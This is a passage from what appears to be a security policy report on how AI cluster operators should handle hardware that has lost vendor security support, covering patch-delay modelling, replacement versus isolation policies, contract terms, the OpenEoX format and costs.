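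When the exploit time falls from 30 days to 5, an owner who patches in 90 days goes from 0.66 open flaws to 0.93, an increase of 42%. For the component that has been unsupported for a year, the number rises by only 7%. Both gain 0.27 flaws, because each flaw becomes usable 25 days sooner, but the proportional increase is larger for the slow patcher, who had fewer open flaws to begin with.

If faster discovery instead doubles the number of flaws, every figure doubles. That adds 0.1 open flaws for an owner who patches in two weeks, 0.93 for one who takes 90 days, and 3.9 for one whose component lost support a year ago. Losing support therefore becomes much riskier if AI mainly helps people find flaws, but patch delay is the more urgent problem if AI mainly helps them write exploits for known flaws. The evidence from 2026 suggests it does both.

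The formulas also show that support is worth little to an owner who doesn't install the fixes. If an owner takes 90 days to install each fix, the number of open flaws starts to rise only 90 days after support ends, because the owner is still installing the last fixes until then. Similarly, a component whose vendor fixes flaws three years late is in about the same state as one that has had no support for three years. An operator could reasonably treat the DGX A100's BMC as unsupported, regardless of its official support status.

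An attacker often needs only one flaw. If flaws turn up at random times, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − exp(−*m*), where *m* is the number in the table. With four flaws a year and an exploit for each after five days, the chance is 9% for an owner who patches in 14 days, 61% for one who patches in 90 days, and 98% after a year without support.

These percentages are too high for most real components, because many flaws are useless to an attacker or impossible to reach. If only one flaw in ten could be exploited, the percentages would fall to 1%, 9% and 33%. The unsupported component would still have about four times as many open flaws as the one patched in 90 days. A second year without support would also matter more, raising the 33% to 55%.

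The calculation leaves out stolen passwords, flaws that only a state knows about, and attacks that chain several flaws. It also assumes that people keep finding flaws in a product after its vendor stops looking. They probably do when the product shares code with newer ones, as BMCs with MegaRAC firmware do. For a rare component with its own code, the number of usable flaws might grow more slowly than the calculation assumes.

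### Comparing the policies

#### Retiring everything at a fixed age

Age is a poor guide to when vendor support ends, though a fixed age limit is the easiest replacement rule to administer because an operator needs only a purchase date. A five-year limit would happen to retire the last of Cisco's H100 servers 12 days before their security support ends. But it would let a Supermicro server delivered on the day of its end-of-life announcement run for two years after Supermicro's commitment to fixes expired. It would also remove A100s whose drivers NVIDIA will probably fix for several more years.

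#### Replacing equipment before security support ends

This is the rule CISA wants agencies to reach by 2028, and it tracks risk more closely than a rule based on age. It requires an end date for each component, and a server should normally stop holding model weights on the earliest of those dates. Planning should start at end of sale, as the Canadian centre advises. Cisco's customers had ample time to budget for a replacement, because security support for the H100 server ended more than five years after it was withdrawn from sale.

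The rule can't be applied when the vendor publishes no date. One cautious solution is to assume a date three years after the end-of-life announcement, the shortest period any of the main server makers has put in writing. Using a later date only if the vendor commits to it gives the vendor a reason to respond.

#### Moving old machines to other work

An unsupported server can still do useful work where a break-in would do little harm, such as running models that anyone can download, processing public data, or testing software. The operator keeps earning from the machine and avoids buying a new one early. If a fleet's purchases grow by half each year, servers between five and six years old make up only about 5% of it, so the operator would not need much low-risk work to keep them busy.

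When an operator reassigns an old server to work that doesn't need model weights, it has to delete the weights and any checkpoints from the server's disks, give the server separate administrator passwords, and move it to a separate network. If the operator only changes the job scheduler's settings, and the server stays on the same management network with the same passwords, an intruder can use it to reach the machines that still hold weights. These changes are easier to make for a whole block of matching servers than for a few machines in the middle of a rack.

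The operator also needs a record of where its model weights are stored. Many companies would first have to build one, especially to cover researchers' copies. For most of them it would be worth building anyway, because it limits the number of machines that need strict protection.

#### Paying for longer support

NIST's control on unsupported components allows support from another source, and a large customer may be able to buy an extra year or two of support from the vendor. The contract has to promise security fixes, not just spare parts and technical help.

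Independent maintenance companies are a weak substitute for the vendor's firmware support. They can replace a failed power supply, but they usually cannot write firmware updates without the source code, or sign processor microcode. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act encourages but does not require manufacturers to release the source code of products past their support period, either publicly or to a company that agrees to keep fixing them. A new maintainer would also need a way to sign its updates.

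#### Isolating what cannot be replaced yet

Isolation leaves the flaws in place but makes them harder to reach. It suits BMCs because only administrators need to contact them. An operator can put them on a network with no route to the internet, allow access only through one closely monitored machine, and stop the BMCs from contacting each other.

Isolation suits network adapters and switches less well, because they have to carry the data. Encrypting traffic before it crosses an unsupported switch would stop an intruder there from reading it, but may not help with an unsupported adapter that can read GPU memory directly. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, suggests running an unsupported server inside a virtual machine on a supported host. This is sensible for an old operating system but doesn't protect old firmware, which sits below the virtual machine.

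Suppose an operator's isolation has a 5% chance of failing at some point in a year, for example through a configuration mistake, and the BMCs behind it have a 98% chance of an open flaw. The chance that both layers are down at once is then about 5%. If the BMCs are supported and patched in 14 days, that chance is about 0.5%. These figures are illustrative and assume that the two failures are independent, but they show why the Canadian centre treats isolation as temporary. When the component behind it is unsupported, isolation provides nearly all the protection.

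#### A rule for each component

The best choice depends on which part has lost support. The table assumes that the cluster holds valuable weights.

| Unsupported part | Preferred action | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver branch | Install a supported branch | Keep the server off sensitive jobs if the upgrade takes more than a few weeks |
| BIOS or BMC | Move the weights elsewhere and reassign or replace the server | Restrict and monitor the management network |
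| Network adapter | Fit a newer model that the server supports | Use the server for work without valuable weights |
| Switch | Install a supported operating system if only the software has expired; otherwise replace the switch | Encrypt the traffic that crosses it |
| Management server | Replace it | Limit the number of machines it can control |

Operators should replace ageing management servers first. They are cheap compared with GPU servers, replacing them does not require scarce AI chips, and one of them may control thousands of machines.

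### Terms to ask for when buying

An operator has the most influence over support before it signs the order. A purchase contract for a weight-bearing cluster could include the following terms:

1. The seller provides security fixes for seven years from the delivery of each unit.
2. This covers all firmware in the product, including code from other suppliers.
3. The seller provides a fix or an effective workaround within 14 days for a flaw that attackers are exploiting, 30 days for any other flaw that could give an attacker control, and 90 days for the rest.
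4. The seller publishes the end of security support for each part number and firmware branch in a machine-readable format, and does not later bring it forward.
5. Fixes do not depend on a separate service contract, and the right to them passes to a new owner.
6. Before support ends, the seller offers extended security fixes at a stated price, or releases what another company would need to provide them.

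Seven years allows for a six-year service life and for some delay between delivery and first use. Counting from delivery protects late buyers.

The 30-day term is demanding but possible. For the MegaRAC login bypass, HPE passed on AMI's fix within the month, while Lenovo took 37 days and GIGABYTE 45. Sellers may rightly object that a rushed BMC update can disable a server, which is one reason to accept a workaround first.

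A company that orders tens of thousands of servers can probably get most of these terms, but a university that orders twenty probably can't. The university could still choose between sellers by their published support periods, as the Canadian centre recommends. Buyers in the EU will also have the Cyber Resilience Act's minimum support period from the end of 2027.

#### Machine-readable end dates

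The fourth term needs a common format because an operator now has to gather end dates from notices, tables, release notes and forum posts. OpenEoX is a proposed standard for publishing these dates so that inventory software can read them. OASIS Open's *OASIS Members Publish White Paper to Advance Global Framework* (2025) lists Cisco, Dell, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Red Hat among OpenEoX's supporters. CISA recommends OpenEoX in its fact sheet on edge devices.

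OpenEoX records the end of security support separately from other dates. In a sample record on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software for the Go programming language, security support ends in March 2028 and end of life follows three months later. A server's owner could load records like this for every part and get a warning a year before the earliest date.

The standard isn't finished. In April 2026, Hagen asked the committee behind it to submit a first draft of the core specification for publication (*Motion for #176*, 2026). A rival format, described in Ecma International's *Common Lifecycle Enumeration Specification* (2025), reached version 1.0 in December 2025. Buyers can ask for either, since software can convert one into the other as long as both contain the date.

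Finding end dates may be harder than agreeing on a format for recording them. Dell supports OpenEoX but still publishes no end dates for its PowerEdge servers. OASIS Open's announcement does not mention NVIDIA, whose products would account for many entries in an AI cluster's inventory.

### What it costs to replace a server a year early

A GPU server bought for $300,000, an illustrative round figure, costs $50,000 a year if it is used for six years and $60,000 a year if it is used for five. Retiring it a year early therefore adds $10,000, or 20%, to the cost of each year of service. At an 8% cost of capital the increase is about $10,200, so interest barely changes it. Over the full six years, the operator needs another server for the sixth year, which costs $60,000 if that server also lasts five years.

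How much early replacement adds to an operator's purchases depends on how fast its fleet is growing. To keep the same number of servers running with a five-year life instead of six, an operator has to buy 20% more each year if its fleet is not growing, about 5% more if its purchases grow by half each year, and 1.6% more if they double. Fast-growing companies can most easily afford early replacement because so few of their machines are old. These figures assume one new server for each old one, but a new server does more work, so the operator could buy fewer.

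The case for replacing unsupported servers depends on how much a model theft would cost. Suppose an operator has 500 servers that are past their end of security support and have a year left in service. Replacing them all would cost about $30 million. If the theft of its best model would cost the operator $1 billion, the purchase pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of theft that year by at least three percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one measure.

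If the company instead moves 450 of the servers to work that doesn't involve valuable weights and replaces only the other 50, the cost falls to $3 million, plus the cost of separating the networks, and the required reduction falls to 0.3 points. Reassignment should therefore usually come before replacement. A company that relies on its own calculation will still tend to keep old machines too long, because much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people.

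Faster patching is cheaper than either. If an eight-GPU server stops for an hour a month to be patched, and its time sells at the H100 contract price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, the lost time costs about $226 a year. Testing and staff add to that, and an update that interrupts a large training run may cost more than the lost hour. But cutting the patch delay from 90 days to 14 removes about nine-tenths of the open flaws on a supported component. An operator that still takes three months to install fixes should shorten that delay before spending $60,000 a server on early replacement.

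### Objections

*Advisory Use of Supported Products*, from New Zealand's NCSC, accepts that replacing unsupported products can be expensive, and weighs the expense against the damage an attack could do. Operators of AI hardware may also be unable to get replacement chips even when they have the money. An empty slot then costs more than the $60,000 calculated above. Zeoli estimates that an H100 in its later years earns about $12,000 a year after running costs, so an operator who retires an eight-GPU server and can't replace it forgoes about $96,000 a year.

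Scarcity is a good reason to keep old servers running, but they don't have to hold sensitive models, so it is a weak argument for leaving weights on them. An operator whose fleet is growing can move those models to its newer machines and give the older ones other work. This leaves fewer machines to run the sensitive models. The best model may need the newest GPUs anyway, but a large user base can push an operator to run it on everything it owns. That operator has to decide whether the extra capacity is worth the risk, and should at least isolate the oldest machines.

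New hardware often has more flaws than old hardware because its firmware has had less testing. Suppose a new component has eight flaws a year and the old one it replaces has two. If attackers need five days per exploit and the owner patches the new component in 14 days, it has an average of 0.2 unpatched flaws that attackers can exploit, compared with about 2 in the old one after a year without support. If the owner takes 90 days to patch, the new component has 1.9, so replacement has almost no advantage. Owners who patch quickly can reduce the early risk further by running a new type of server on less sensitive work for its first few months, though this doesn't help with permanent flaws in the chip itself.

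When one part of a server loses vendor support, the operator can often replace that part instead of the whole server. At an illustrative price of $1,500 per network adapter, replacing all eight in a server costs $12,000, a fifth of the cost of replacing the server a year early. A new switch can serve many servers, and sometimes a new operating system is enough.

The replacement has to be a newer model, because a spare card with the same part number has the same end-of-support date. The Cyber Resilience Act also exempts identical spare parts from its support duty, but according to Orrick, it covers spare parts that differ from the original. The newer card must also work with the rest of the server. If the server boots over the network, its BIOS must trust Microsoft's 2023 certificate.

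Partial replacement works least well for the BMC, which is usually built into the server's main board. If the BMC's support ends first, the owner can pay for longer support, isolate the BMC, or take the weights off the server. Buyers could avoid this problem by choosing designs with the BMC on a removable card, provided the server maker promises to sell newer cards for the old board.
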